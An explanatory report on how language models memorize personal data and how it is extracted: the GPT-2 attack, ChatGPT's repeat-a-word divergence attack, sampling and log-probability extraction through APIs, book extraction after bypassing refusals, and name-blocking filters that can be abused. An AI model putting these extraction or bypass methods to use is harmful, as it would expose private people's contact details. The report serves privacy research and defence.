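# Model access tiers and personal information learned in training

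## What a model retains about people, and the ways developers give access to it

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large collection of documents, mostly copied from the web. Training adjusts the model's billions of weights, or parameters, until it is good at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. The collection includes names, home addresses, phone numbers and court records, along with textbooks and research papers on dangerous subjects. Some of this material stays in the weights after training. Whether an outsider can extract it depends partly on the model and partly on the access its developer gives, which may be a chat window, a programming interface or a copy of the weights.

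### The GPT-2 study

OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. At the time, most researchers expected a model of this kind to leak very little of its training data. They associated leaks with overfitting, in which a model does much better on its training text than on new text, and GPT-2 hardly overfitted. Its prediction error was only about 10% lower on its training text.

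In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues from Google, OpenAI, Apple and four universities got GPT-2 to print a real person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number, all correct. The USENIX Security Symposium published the paper in 2021. The prompt began "East Stroudsburg Stroudsburg", according to Google's *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models* (2020). The person had put the details online as the contact for a software project, and allowed the researchers to use the example.

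The attack had two steps. The first was to generate a great deal of text: 200,000 samples from an empty prompt, 200,000 more with extra randomness in the opening tokens, and 200,000 that began with a few words from unrelated web pages. The second was to pick out the samples that GPT-2 had probably copied. The obvious measure is perplexity, which is low when the model gives each token a high probability. For a text of n tokens it is

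exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(token i | the tokens before it) ).

Perplexity alone worked badly, because a model also gives high probability to trivial text, such as the numbers from 1 to 100 or one phrase repeated many times. So the researchers compared GPT-2's score with a second measure, either from a smaller version of GPT-2 or from zlib, an ordinary file-compression program. If a text is easy for GPT-2 to predict but hard for zlib to compress, the most likely explanation is that the text was in GPT-2's training data.

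Web searches and a comparison by OpenAI with the training data confirmed that 604 of the 1,800 candidate samples were memorized. With the best combination of methods, 67 of 100 candidates were memorized. Most of the memorized samples were mundane text such as headlines, error logs and software licences, but 46 named individuals outside the news and 32 contained contact details, half of them belonging to private individuals. Some of the text was no longer on the web pages it came from.

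The 604 samples came out of 600,000, or one in a thousand. That is a minimum, because the researchers checked no more than 1,800. The attack was indiscriminate and did not let the attacker choose a person in advance. *Does GPT-2 know your phone number?*, a plain-language account by Wallace, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), answers its title question with "Most likely not." All of the data had also been public at some point, but the researchers replied that context matters, since someone who posts a phone number for users of a piece of software has not agreed to its appearing in a chatbot's answer to a stranger. Researchers have since extracted training text from commercial models as well.

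### Memorization, extraction, removal, suppression

*Memorization* means that a piece of training data is present in the weights in encoded form, whether or not anyone can get it out. *Extraction* means making the model output that data exactly or almost exactly. The legal essay *The Files are in the Computer* (2024) correctly treats a model's output of training text as a symptom of memorization, since the text is in the weights before anyone prompts the model.

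Researchers can't read memorized text directly from a model's weights, so they measure how much they can extract and treat the result as a lower bound on what the model has memorized. The usual test comes from *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022). A string s is extractable with k tokens of context if the training data contains a k-token passage p followed directly by s, and the model outputs s when prompted with p and choosing the most probable token at each step. For example, if the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes the first four words with the right number, the number is extractable with four words of context.

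*Membership inference* is a weaker attack that works out whether a given text was in the training data. The second step of the GPT-2 attack applied it to the model's own output. Membership inference can also do harm by itself. If a model were trained only on one clinic's records, finding that someone's record was among them would reveal that the person was a patient.

The remaining two terms describe what a developer can do about the information a model retains. *Removal* eliminates the influence of chosen training data from the weights. *Suppression* stops information from appearing in outputs, though it may remain in the weights. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains why removal is hard. A developer can't delete a training example from a model like a row from a database, because the example has no identifiable place in the model. The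 dependable method is to take the example out of the training data and train a new model from scratch, which is often prohibitively expensive. Suppression is cheaper. A developer can train the model a little further so that it avoids the topic, or add a filter that blocks certain answers.

A filter can block a phone number from a model's output, but the number stays in the weights. Removing it from the weights does not guarantee that the model will never output it, since a model that has seen many phone numbers can still produce a particular one that it never saw. The literature uses *unlearning* for both suppression and removal, which causes much confusion. The survey *SoK* (2025) calls suppression the more pragmatic option because full erasure is hard to guarantee, and *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) argues that existing methods can suppress a model's output of knowledge that remains in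 its internal representations.

### What makes a text more likely to stay

Carlini, Lee and colleagues measured three causes of memorization. They worked mainly with GPT-Neo, a family of models with up to 6 billion parameters, trained on a text collection called the Pile. Because the Pile is public, they could give a model the beginning of a training passage and check whether it reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly.

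Carlini and colleagues found that models reproduced more of their training text when the model was larger, the text was repeated more often, or the prompt was longer. On a sample weighted towards repeated text, a model ten times larger reproduced 19 percentage points more of the passages. To test whether larger models were just better at guessing, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had trained on different data. It completed about 6% of them, against 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, so most of the effect was memory. The chance of extraction also rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies, and a few copies were sometimes enough. With 50 tokens of the original context, 33% of the passages were extractable from the largest model; with 450 tokens, 65% were. An attacker who does not already have the surrounding text can therefore extract much less, and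 a company selling access could reduce the risk by limiting prompt length, as the researchers pointed out.

These percentages are high because the sample deliberately over-represents repeated passages. A 6-billion-parameter model was estimated to have memorized at least 1% of the Pile as a whole.

Observation of this kind cannot fully separate a passage that is easy to learn from one that occurs often. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled experiment in *Hubble*. They trained models in pairs on the same data, except that one model in each pair also received invented biographies, book passages and test questions, inserted at random anywhere from zero to 256 times. Models memorized less from the same number of copies when the corpus had 500 billion tokens than when it had 100 billion. The 8-billion-parameter models memorized after fewer copies than the 1-billion-parameter ones.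 When the insertions came only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had lost them, and when they came only in the last quarter, it retained more than usual.

Within a family of models, larger ones memorize more, but size is a poor predictor of memorization across families. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) again found that memorization grows with size, but the rate varied widely between families, and a more capable model did not necessarily memorize more.

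*Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) directly measures how often models reproduce personal data (in EU law, any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person). It takes 483 real email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from the Pile and prompts models from the Pythia family, which were also trained on the Pile, with up to 80 tokens of the text before each one. The 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced 13.6% of them exactly, and the smallest, with 160 million parameters, reproduced 2.7%. The 6.9-billion-parameter model got almost 20% of the email addresses and 14% of the IP addresses right, but only about 3% of phone numbers without a country code. The gap between email addresses and phone numbers is perhaps unsurprising, as an email address often contains its owner's name and the name of an organisation, while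 a phone number contains few such clues.

*Position* (2025), subtitled *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, calls verbatim recitation of pre-training data overrated as a privacy threat, especially for text that a model was trained on fewer than four times. The GPT-2 results are more compatible with this view than they look. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues stressed that some of their strings came from a single document, but the rarest of the random strings they list occurred ten times within its document, and OpenAI trained on the whole dataset about twelve times, so GPT-2 was trained on that string roughly 120 times. Someone whose address appears once in a modern corpus of trillions of tokens is probably fairly safe from recitation, but contact details tend to repeat. For example, a signature block goes out with every message to a mailing list. In the *Hubble* experiments, 16 copies were enough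 for an attacker who already had the rest of a biography to fill in the missing detail almost every time, at least with the larger model and the smaller corpus.

### Records, associations and abilities

A model can hold at least three different sorts of thing, and they call for different remedies.

A verbatim record is a string that the model can reproduce exactly, such as the signature block or the software licence. The 50-token test detects only verbatim records.

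An association is a link between two items, such as a name and an email address, that survives a change of wording. Wei and colleagues isolated associations by training models on many paraphrases of each biography instead of exact copies. The models could still supply the personal details. When the number of repetitions was high, the larger model trained on paraphrases was more accurate, given only a name, than the one trained on identical copies. A check for word-for-word copying would miss this kind of leak. A model may also retain some details about a person and not others, such as an employer but not the birthday in the next sentence.

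A general ability, such as reasoning about biology, does not come from any one document. Bogen and colleagues similarly distinguish *observed information*, which is literally in the training data, from *latent information*, which a model can derive from patterns across the data, and *higher-order concepts*, which are knowledge and skills built out of both.

Personal data mostly takes the form of records and associations because details such as phone numbers are arbitrary. A model can't work out a phone number from general understanding, so if it reliably gives the right one, the number must have been in data it received. Hazardous content, meaning training material such as some biological or chemical knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm, more often contributes to an ability. A model's knowledge of how to make a toxic molecule may draw on thousands of textbook chapters and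 journal articles, most of them harmless, which also serve medicine and industry. Bogen and colleagues point out that a developer can remove a specific paper on designing viruses from the training data, but can't remove the general know-how by deleting a list of documents without also losing useful chemistry.

The division is a rule of thumb. A particular genetic sequence is both hazardous and a verbatim record, and an ability can produce personal data. Bogen and colleagues describe a model that infers someone's state of health from public facts supplied by a user and from what it learned about similar people, though it may never have trained on any text about that person. How well this works varies. In one *Hubble* test, the model had to match a personality description to one of ten usernames whose chat logs had appeared 64 times in its training data, and the best result was 34%, compared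 with 10% for guessing. When the model instead had to pick the description that matched a username, it did little better than chance.

### From fully closed to fully open

The type of access a developer gives determines who can reach the information in a model's weights. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged the options on a scale with six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access, cloud-based or API access, downloadable, and fully open. (An API, or application programming interface, lets a user's own software send requests to the model.) Staged release is really a schedule. The standard example is GPT-2, which OpenAI released in four sizes over nine months in 2019 while it studied possible misuse.

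The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists seven levels of access. It leaves out staged release and adds a level for APIs that allow fine-tuning, in which users train the model further on their own data. It also separates releases of weights, data and code that have licence restrictions from those that don't. What a user can extract depends less on the licence than on what the user physically has, so for this purpose the two lists reduce to the following.

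| Level | What the user can send | What the user can see | What the user can change | What the user can keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Whatever the developer publishes | Nothing | Nothing of the model |
| Hosted | Prompts, through one app or website | Answers | Settings in the app, if any | The answers |
| API | Prompts from the user's own programs, up to a rate limit | Answers and, with some APIs, log probabilities | Instructions and sampling settings | Answers and any scores |
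| API with fine-tuning | Prompts and training examples | The customised model's answers | The model's behaviour, by training on the developer's servers | Answers, but no copy of the weights |
| Downloadable (open weights) | Anything, in any quantity | Weights, internal states and all probabilities | Everything, including the safeguards | The model, permanently |
| Fully open | The same | Training data and code as well | The training process too | All of it |

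The GPT-2 attack used log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities a model gives to tokens. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues assumed an attacker who could obtain the probability of any text but could not inspect the weights. An API that returns only words gives an attacker less information. When a model and its training data are both public, extraction is partly unnecessary, since anyone can search the data directly. This openness also makes auditing possible. Subramani and colleagues could run their test only because the Pile and the Pythia models were both public.

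Who can use a model is a separate question from how much access they get. Solaiman notes that a developer can restrict any of the middle levels of access to selected users or open them to the public. Restrictions work better on a hosted model than on a downloaded one, because the host can cancel an account, whereas a researcher with a copy of the weights can pass it to a colleague. In 2022 the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, leaked 12 days after its developer had begun a cautious hosted release.

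Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, uses the term *structured access* for controlling the use of a model through an interface. The developer lets people use the model without giving them a file they could copy. This requires both use controls, which govern who may do what with the system, and modification controls, which stop users from removing the use controls. Shevlane meant the term broadly. His early example was the API for OpenAI's GPT-3, and an ordinary commercial API still fits much of his description. In the sections that follow, the term has a narrower meaning: access through an interface the developer controls, where a user's identity and purpose determine which restrictions apply. A vetted biologist who may ask questions that the public version refuses has structured access in this sense, but a customer with a credit card and a standard API key does not.

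Each access tier can be judged by what a user can extract now and by what the developer can still suppress later, and a model may do well on one but not the other. An API may leak a phone number, but its operator can later add a filter that takes effect for every user at once. A downloadable model may be quite hard to extract anything from when it is released, until somebody finds a better attack. By then, as Bengio and colleagues point out, the developer can neither recall the copies nor make their owners install a fix. GPT-2 has been free to download since 2019, and OpenAI cannot remove that fax number from the copies people already have.

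## Extraction through an API that returns text

The developers of the leading commercial models run them on their own servers. A customer with *API-only access* can send prompts and receive answers, but cannot download the weights or use several of the tools that researchers use on downloadable models. An attacker can still extract training data through the API, but it may take many attempts.

### What the attacker controls

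The attacker can write any prompt and send it as often as the account allows. The answers usually differ because, at each position, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and the developer's software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Many APIs let the customer adjust the draw with a setting called temperature. At zero the software takes the most probable token, and at higher values it is more likely to draw less probable ones.

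The attacker can't choose the decoding method, the procedure that turns the model's probabilities into text. Researchers with a copy of a model can, for example, use beam search, which develops several continuations in parallel and keeps those with the highest overall probability. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues note in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) that beam search can reproduce an entire book from an open-weight Llama model, but they could not use it through the commercial APIs they tested. An API customer also sees at most a few of the probabilities and none of the model's internal states.

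Chat training is a further obstacle because a chatbot replies to text that a plain language model would continue. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, gave ChatGPT the beginning of a memorized passage about the BBC and asked it to continue. It replied that the information about staff numbers was incomplete. The usual test of extractability, which supplies the start of a training passage and checks whether the model's next 50 tokens match, therefore works poorly on chatbots even when they have memorized the passage.

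### How many samples an extraction takes

The usual test also allows only one attempt, with the most probable token at every step. A customer can make thousands. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore measure the chance of success over repeated attempts. Suppose that one sample yields the target text with probability q. It misses with probability 1 − q, and n independent samples all miss with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance that the target appears at least once is therefore

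1 − (1 − q)^n.

To reach a chance of p, the attacker needs at least log(1 − p) / log(1 − q) samples.

| Chance per sample (q) | Samples for an even chance | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.162 | 4 | 17 |
| 0.001 | 693 | 2,995 |
| 0.000001 | about 693,000 | about 3 million |

The value in the first row comes from a test by Hayes and colleagues, who gave Pythia 12B the first 50 tokens of a training passage and checked whether it produced the next 50. The model's top choice was correct for the first 36 tokens, but the correct 37th token ranked second, so the one-attempt test recorded a failure. Random sampling produced the full passage 16.2% of the time.

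Of 10,000 passages from a collection of emails, the one-attempt test extracted 1.3% from Pythia 2.8B and 3.07% from Pythia 12B. With unlimited sampling, the figures rose to 9.04% and 16.07%. The one-attempt test can also overstate the risk from someone who makes only a few attempts. If a passage counts as extractable only when the attacker has at least an even chance of getting it, the attacker needed more than 17 samples per passage to match the one-attempt rate for Pythia 2.8B. All these figures assume the attacker already has the 50 tokens before the target.

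More samples do not help when q is zero. The software in these experiments drew only from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, so it could never produce a passage containing a token ranked 41st or lower.

A rate limit caps n, the number of samples an attacker can draw. Its effect depends on q, the probability that a single sample contains the text. With 1,000 samples, an attacker has a 63% chance of obtaining a text with q = 0.001 but only a 0.1% chance with q = 0.000001. The limit is most useful for weakly memorized text and does little to protect a signature block that the model produces in one of every ten samples. An attacker with several accounts can draw several times as many samples.

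Price is a weaker barrier. In 2023 OpenAI charged $0.002 per thousand output tokens for one of the models Nasr and colleagues tested. At that rate, 693,000 answers of 50 tokens each would cost about $69. At one query per second, the extraction would take eight days, which gives the developer time to notice hundreds of thousands of near-identical prompts in its logs and close the account, though logs are less useful against an extraction that succeeds on the fourth attempt.

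The formula gives the chance that the target appears somewhere among the answers, but the attacker still has to recognise it. Hayes and colleagues point out that someone can often check a phone or credit card number by outside means. Checking is easy with a handful of candidates, but an attacker who collects 693 answers to obtain one phone number may have hundreds of different numbers to try.

### What log probabilities add

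Some APIs return log probabilities along with the text. In *Beyond Indistinguishability*, Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026) compared what the main providers offered. The APIs for GPT-4 and Gemini could return the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each position, and Microsoft's Azure service for OpenAI models could return those of the top five. Anthropic's API for Claude and OpenAI's API for GPT-5 returned none, and the GPT-5 API also gave customers no control over decoding.

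An attacker who has log probabilities and a candidate text can calculate q without sampling until the text appears. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so its log probability is the sum of theirs. If q is one in a million, the text will appear about once in a million samples, but calculating q takes at most one query per token, provided that every token is among those the API reports. The attacker can also see which tokens ranked below the most likely one. In the Pythia example, the correct 37th token would have been listed second, and the attacker could have added it to the prompt and continued.

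Liu and colleagues define a security level for such APIs, modelled on how cryptographers rate ciphers. An API is *(l, b)-inextractable* if an attacker needs at least 2^b queries on average to make it output any protected sequence of l tokens. That is about a thousand queries at b = 10 and about a million at b = 20.

To estimate b, they look at the rank of each correct token in the model's list of probabilities. If the correct token is ranked r, the best an attacker can do by adjusting the sampling settings is to restrict the draw to the top r tokens and make them equally likely. That gives the correct token a chance of 1/r. The chance of getting the whole sequence in one attempt is then at most the product of these fractions, and over n attempts the bound is

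1 − (1 − (1/r₁) · (1/r₂) · … · (1/r_l))^n.

For instance, if nine tokens of a ten-token string rank first and the other ranks third, an ideal attacker succeeds one time in three.

A real attacker would do worse, because choosing the best settings at every step requires knowing the ranks of the correct tokens, which means already knowing the text. The bound is meant for developers who want to plan for the worst case. Liu and colleagues tested it on open models, where they could simulate different API rules, and did not attack any live service.

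One test of Llama 3.1 8B used passages from books. About 20% of the sequences were extractable within 2^32 (roughly 4 billion) queries. The share was 0.4% in a version further trained to follow instructions and avoid verbatim copying, and restricting the probabilities that the API returned reduced it to 0.03%. A developer can restrict these probabilities at any time for every customer at once, but customers who use them for legitimate purposes, such as measuring how confident a model is, lose them too.

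### Membership inference from text alone

A customer can estimate a model's word probabilities by sampling repeatedly from an API that returns only text. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) uses such estimates to work out whether a given passage was in a commercial model's training data.

For each word in the passage, the method gives the model all the preceding text, requests the next word several times, and records how often the correct one is returned. Words of similar meaning earn partial credit, since a few samples would otherwise produce many estimates of zero. The average logarithm of these estimates over the passage approximates the score that log probabilities would have given. The method then repeats the process twice with other text placed before the passage, first using texts known to be in the training data and then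 texts known not to be. The two kinds of added text affect the scores of passages from the training data differently than those of other passages, which makes the training passages easier to pick out.

Niu and colleagues tested the method on GPT-5-Chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude-4.5-Haiku, all released in 2025, using 120 passages that had been in training data and 120 that had not. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the passages outside the training data, the method identified an average of 42% of the training passages across the three models. It identified 22% for Claude-4.5-Haiku and 37% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, which implies about 67% for GPT-5-Chat. Testing a 32-word passage takes nearly a thousand short queries, because the method uses ten samples per word and three versions of each prompt.

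Half of the passages in this test came from the training data. If only ten of an attacker's thousand candidate texts were in the training data, the method would find about four of them and produce about 50 false alarms. It is therefore more useful to an author who already suspects that a company trained on a particular text than to someone searching for victims.

Liu and colleagues proved that resistance to membership inference does not guarantee resistance to extraction, or vice versa. Membership inference depends on how much training raised the probability of a text, while extraction depends on how high the probability is after training. Suppose training raises the probability of a private sentence from one in a trillion to one in a million. That millionfold increase may be easy to detect, but an attacker would still need about 693,000 samples for an even chance of seeing the sentence.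 Conversely, a model may produce a famous quotation on request whether or not a particular book containing it was in the training data.

### ChatGPT in 2023

In July 2023 Nasr and colleagues found they could extract training data from ChatGPT, then running on OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, through its ordinary API. The model had at first seemed unusually safe. When they asked it to repeat short random strings and continue, only 0.02% of the 50 million tokens it generated belonged to a 50-token sequence copied from the web, compared with about 0.85% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model that continues text instead of chatting.

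The researchers then found that when they asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, it eventually stopped and produced unrelated text, some of it copied from its training data. This prompt made memorized text appear about 150 times as often. With $200 in queries, they obtained more than 10,000 different memorized passages, the longest over 4,000 characters, and they estimated that a larger budget would yield more than ten times as many. The output included dozens of people's contact details, such as an email signature.

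OpenAI had not published the training data, so the researchers checked outputs against a nine-terabyte database that combined four public collections of web text. They counted an output as a copy only if at least 50 consecutive tokens matched. They had found no accidental overlap longer than 25 tokens between the collections and news articles written later, and they doubled that length to set the minimum.

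Chat training had suppressed the memorized text without removing it, and one odd prompt could undo the suppression. However, the attack could not target a particular person's details, and it did not work on any other commercial model the researchers tried. The researchers reported the attack to OpenAI on August 30, 2023, and waited 90 days before publishing.

### Thirteen books and four commercial models

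Ahmed and colleagues tested newer systems between mid-August and mid-September 2025: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. They tried to extract thirteen books, eleven of them under copyright in the United States. For each book, they gave the model a sentence or two from the opening, asked it to continue word for word, and then kept asking for more without supplying any more of the book. Gemini and Grok complied with the first request, but the researchers had to bypass safeguards before Claude and GPT-4.1 would do so.

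Near-verbatim recall measures the share of a book that a model reproduces in order and almost exactly. A program finds runs of words that are identical in the book and the output. It joins runs with no more than two other words between them and discards any result shorter than 20 words. It then joins again across gaps of up to ten words and discards anything shorter than 100. Recall is the number of remaining words divided by the length of the book in words. The 100-word minimum makes a coincidental match very unlikely, which is important when the training data is secret, but it also excludes a perfect copy of an isolated 90-word paragraph.

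These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Safeguards bypassed? | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage | Cost of continuing the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

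Claude also reproduced at least 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. In most of the experiments, however, recall was 10% or less. The first step failed with all four models for one of the thirteen books, the romance novel *The Duchess War*. It also failed with all four for a fourteenth book, a control novel published in July 2025, too late to be in any of the models' training data.

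A low percentage can still be a lot of text. The 4.0% extracted from GPT-4.1 is about 3,200 words, and the 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* extracted from Grok is about 3,700.

Ahmed and colleagues warn against using the figures to rank the models, because they adjusted the settings separately for each one and mostly reported the best run. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, but the researchers extracted more when they started afresh at each chapter and retried after refusals. The 4.0% figure therefore partly reflects these refusals and is a poor guide to how much of the book the model had memorized.

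The researchers notified the four companies on September 9, 2025. When they checked again 90 days later, the procedure still worked on some of the systems. Developers have since released newer models, and we can't tell from these results how much the procedure would extract from them.

### Real email addresses from nearly empty prompts

In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) measured how many real email addresses and phone numbers they could extract from seven open models, using only the text that an API would return. All seven were trained on the Pile, which includes a large public archive of emails from the energy company Enron, so the researchers could check every output against 86,689 addresses known to be in the training data.

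The largest model was GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters. The attacker sent it 5,000 prompts, each a blank email header with lines such as "From:" and "To:" left empty. Over three runs, the answers contained an average of 374 different real addresses. Prompts that used the first twelve words of actual training emails yielded only slightly more, 413. Many of the Enron emails begin with something like a blank header, which probably explains why the attacker needed to know so little. Phone numbers were harder to get, with 76 from the blank header and 180 from the real opening words.

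The 374 addresses are about 0.4% of those in the archive, and the attacker could not choose which ones appeared. GPT-J has no chat training or filters, so a commercial chatbot would probably respond differently to a blank header.

Nasr and colleagues had earlier measured how much of GPT-J's memorized text an attacker can find without knowing the training data. They prompted the model with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia. After several hundred billion tokens of output, they had recovered about 35% of the test-set passages that the model could complete when given the true beginning. At the 2023 price of $0.002 per thousand tokens, an attacker using a commercial API would pay $200,000 for every hundred billion tokens.

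### From a famous book to a private person

An attacker looking for one person's details lacks most of the advantages that Ahmed and colleagues had with *Harry Potter*. They chose most of their books because an earlier study found that a Llama model had memorized much of their text. Text from a bestseller appears on the web in many copies and quotations. The researchers also had the full text of each book, so they could supply the opening and check the model's output against the rest. Each passage the model produced then served as context for the next.

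Information about someone who appears on only three web pages is usually harder to extract. In the Enron experiments, Makhlouf and colleagues recovered 1,191 of the 4,422 addresses that occurred at least 50 times in the training data, or 27%. They recovered only three of the 1,806 addresses that occurred once. These totals combine 63 runs across seven models, so a single attack would find fewer. The rate stayed below 1% for addresses with up to 13 occurrences and rose steeply after that. A page count can understate how often a string occurs, though, because one page may repeat it many times, as in the GPT-2 study by Carlini and colleagues.

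Even a whole book can be in the training data without being extractable. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) describes an attempt to extract the novel *Sandman Slim*, which is known to have been in Llama's training data. The procedure that works on heavily memorized books produced a variety of plausible continuations, but none matched the real text.

Because of their 100-word minimum, the book experiments could also miss a leak that matters to a private person, such as a correct phone number in an otherwise invented paragraph.

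### Telling a memorized address from a guess

A language model prompted with "please send an email to" will nearly always produce something that looks like an address. Makhlouf and colleagues gave GPT-Neo 1.3B similar prompts and got an average of 1,632 different addresses per run, of which 27 were in the Enron data. Prompts made of blank email headers did better with GPT-J, but only 7.5% of those addresses matched. Without the Enron data, an attacker could not easily have told which addresses were real. Studies that count every string formatted like an address can therefore greatly exaggerate a leak.

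A match with the training data is not conclusive either. Many Enron addresses follow the pattern first.last@enron.com, so a model that has learned the pattern can construct a correct address from a name. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) proposes a control that measures the probability the model assigns to comparable texts that were not in its training data, and accepts a claim of extraction only if the target's probability is clearly higher. For an email address, the comparison could use invented employees of the same company. If the model assigns their addresses an equally high probability, it is probably applying the pattern.

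Hayes and colleagues ran a control of this kind on their own method, since a model might produce almost anything by luck with enough attempts. They tested the Enron emails alongside 10,000 emails that Pythia 2.8B had not trained on. With 500,000 samples per passage, 4.4% of the training passages had at least a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 0.3% of the others.

A lucky guess is easier to rule out with phone numbers because their digits are arbitrary. If an attacker knows the area code and the other seven digits are random, each guess has a one in ten million chance of being right. The chance that 1,000 guesses include the correct number is about one in ten thousand.

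Makhlouf and colleagues count correct guesses as leaks too, since a real person's address is exposed either way. But the remedies differ, because deleting an address from the training data prevents memorization but not a correct guess.

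## Filters on questions and answers

A *filter* is a check outside the model that blocks, alters or reroutes a prompt or an answer. It examines only the text, so a filter that stops email addresses will stop one whether the model memorized it or guessed it. The developer can change a filter without retraining the model, but the filter works only in the products where the developer has installed it.

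### One request through the layers

Suppose a user gives a commercial chatbot a former colleague's full name and asks for her home address. The request may pass through up to four layers, depending on the service.

A program may check the prompt before the model answers. The simplest kind searches for forbidden strings, such as the colleague's name. A more complex kind is a *classifier*, a separate and usually smaller model that sorts text into categories, such as requests for private information and everything else. A check on the prompt misses a question that identifies the colleague by her job and town instead of her name. It also misses leaks that nobody asked for. For example, the repeated-word prompt used against ChatGPT in 2023 contained nothing related to the email signature that came out.

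The main model may then decline to answer, because its developer has trained it on examples of requests to refuse. This trained refusal is part of the same weights that hold the address, so it is not strictly a filter. It can consider the whole conversation and treat a dentist's office address differently from her home address. However, the model can't verify what the user tells it, for instance that he is the colleague's doctor. Refusals also depend on wording, and the researchers who extracted books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 in 2025 first had to get around them. A developer can also add hidden instructions, known as a system prompt, to every conversation. Binns and Edwards (2024) note in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* that these could include a list of people to avoid, but they expect such instructions to fail sometimes and to make the model less useful for legitimate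 questions about people.

If the model does answer, another program may check the answer. The answer contains the address itself, so this check can catch a leak that could not have been predicted from the prompt. But a colleague's street address looks much like a restaurant's, and the program needs either a list or context to tell them apart. Chatbots also usually display an answer as they generate it, so the user may have read the first half before the check stops the second.

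In the last layer, the service can refuse a flagged request or reroute it to a less capable model. Rerouting suits hazardous content because a weaker model is less able to produce it. It would do little to protect the colleague, since the weaker model may have memorized her address too.

### The names ChatGPT would not write

Around the start of December 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". It stopped partway through its answer, erased it and displayed an error message, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. Users soon found five more names that had the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported that including "David Mayer" anywhere in a prompt ended the chat.

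The block was in the ChatGPT apps. In *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why*, Willison pointed out that it didn't affect OpenAI's API, so programmers could still get answers containing all six names.

OpenAI first said that ChatGPT may sometimes withhold information about people to protect their privacy. It later said that one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake, and it removed that block within days. The New York Times' *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024) reported that OpenAI would not comment on individual cases. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that the other five names still produced the error after the fix.

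The reasons for the other five blocks are conjecture, though well founded for some of the names. In 2023 ChatGPT generated a claim that Hood, an Australian mayor, had been found guilty in a bribery case involving Note Printing Australia. His lawyers said he had reported the bribes (Fortune, 2023). He threatened to sue for defamation. According to Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names*, ChatGPT was already failing on his name about a month later. ChatGPT also invented an accusation of sexual harassment against Turley, an American law professor, and cited a *Washington Post* article that did not exist. Turley (2024), in *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, writes that he never sued and that OpenAI never contacted him. Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had posted about using EU law to make OpenAI delete his data. Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, said he had not asked for a block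 and didn't know why there was one. Nobody has found a reason for the block on Faber, a television news anchor.

Binns and Edwards describe an earlier case with a clearer cause. In April 2023, Alexander Hanff asked OpenAI to erase his data from the model after discovering that ChatGPT was giving people answers that described him as dead. By his account, OpenAI responded by filtering his name. He objected that filtering his name did not erase his data and demanded that the company delete the models, which it apparently did not do.

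A name list blocks a name for everyone who shares it. "David Mayer" might be a theatre historian in Manchester, the banking heir David Mayer de Rothschild or someone else. After OpenAI lifted the block, ChatGPT told Entrepreneur that the name was relatively common and asked which person the magazine meant. The historian, who died in 2023 at the age of 94, had for years faced thwarted travel plans and frozen payments because a Chechen rebel on a terror watch list had used his name as an alias. OpenAI would not say whether his case was connected to the block.

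The same list can also miss answers about the person it is supposed to cover. An answer about "the mayor who once worked at Note Printing Australia" identifies Hood without naming him. A more sophisticated filter could look for such descriptions, but Binns and Edwards expect even this filter to block too much in some cases and too little in others.

Since a single blocked name could end a chat, people could use one to disrupt someone else's work. Researchers demonstrated this by putting blocked names in hard-to-read text inside images, according to TechRound. A user who asked ChatGPT about such an image would lose the session without knowing why. A name buried in a long contract or web page would presumably have the same effect. Replacing the name with a blank, instead of ending the chat, would mostly solve this problem.

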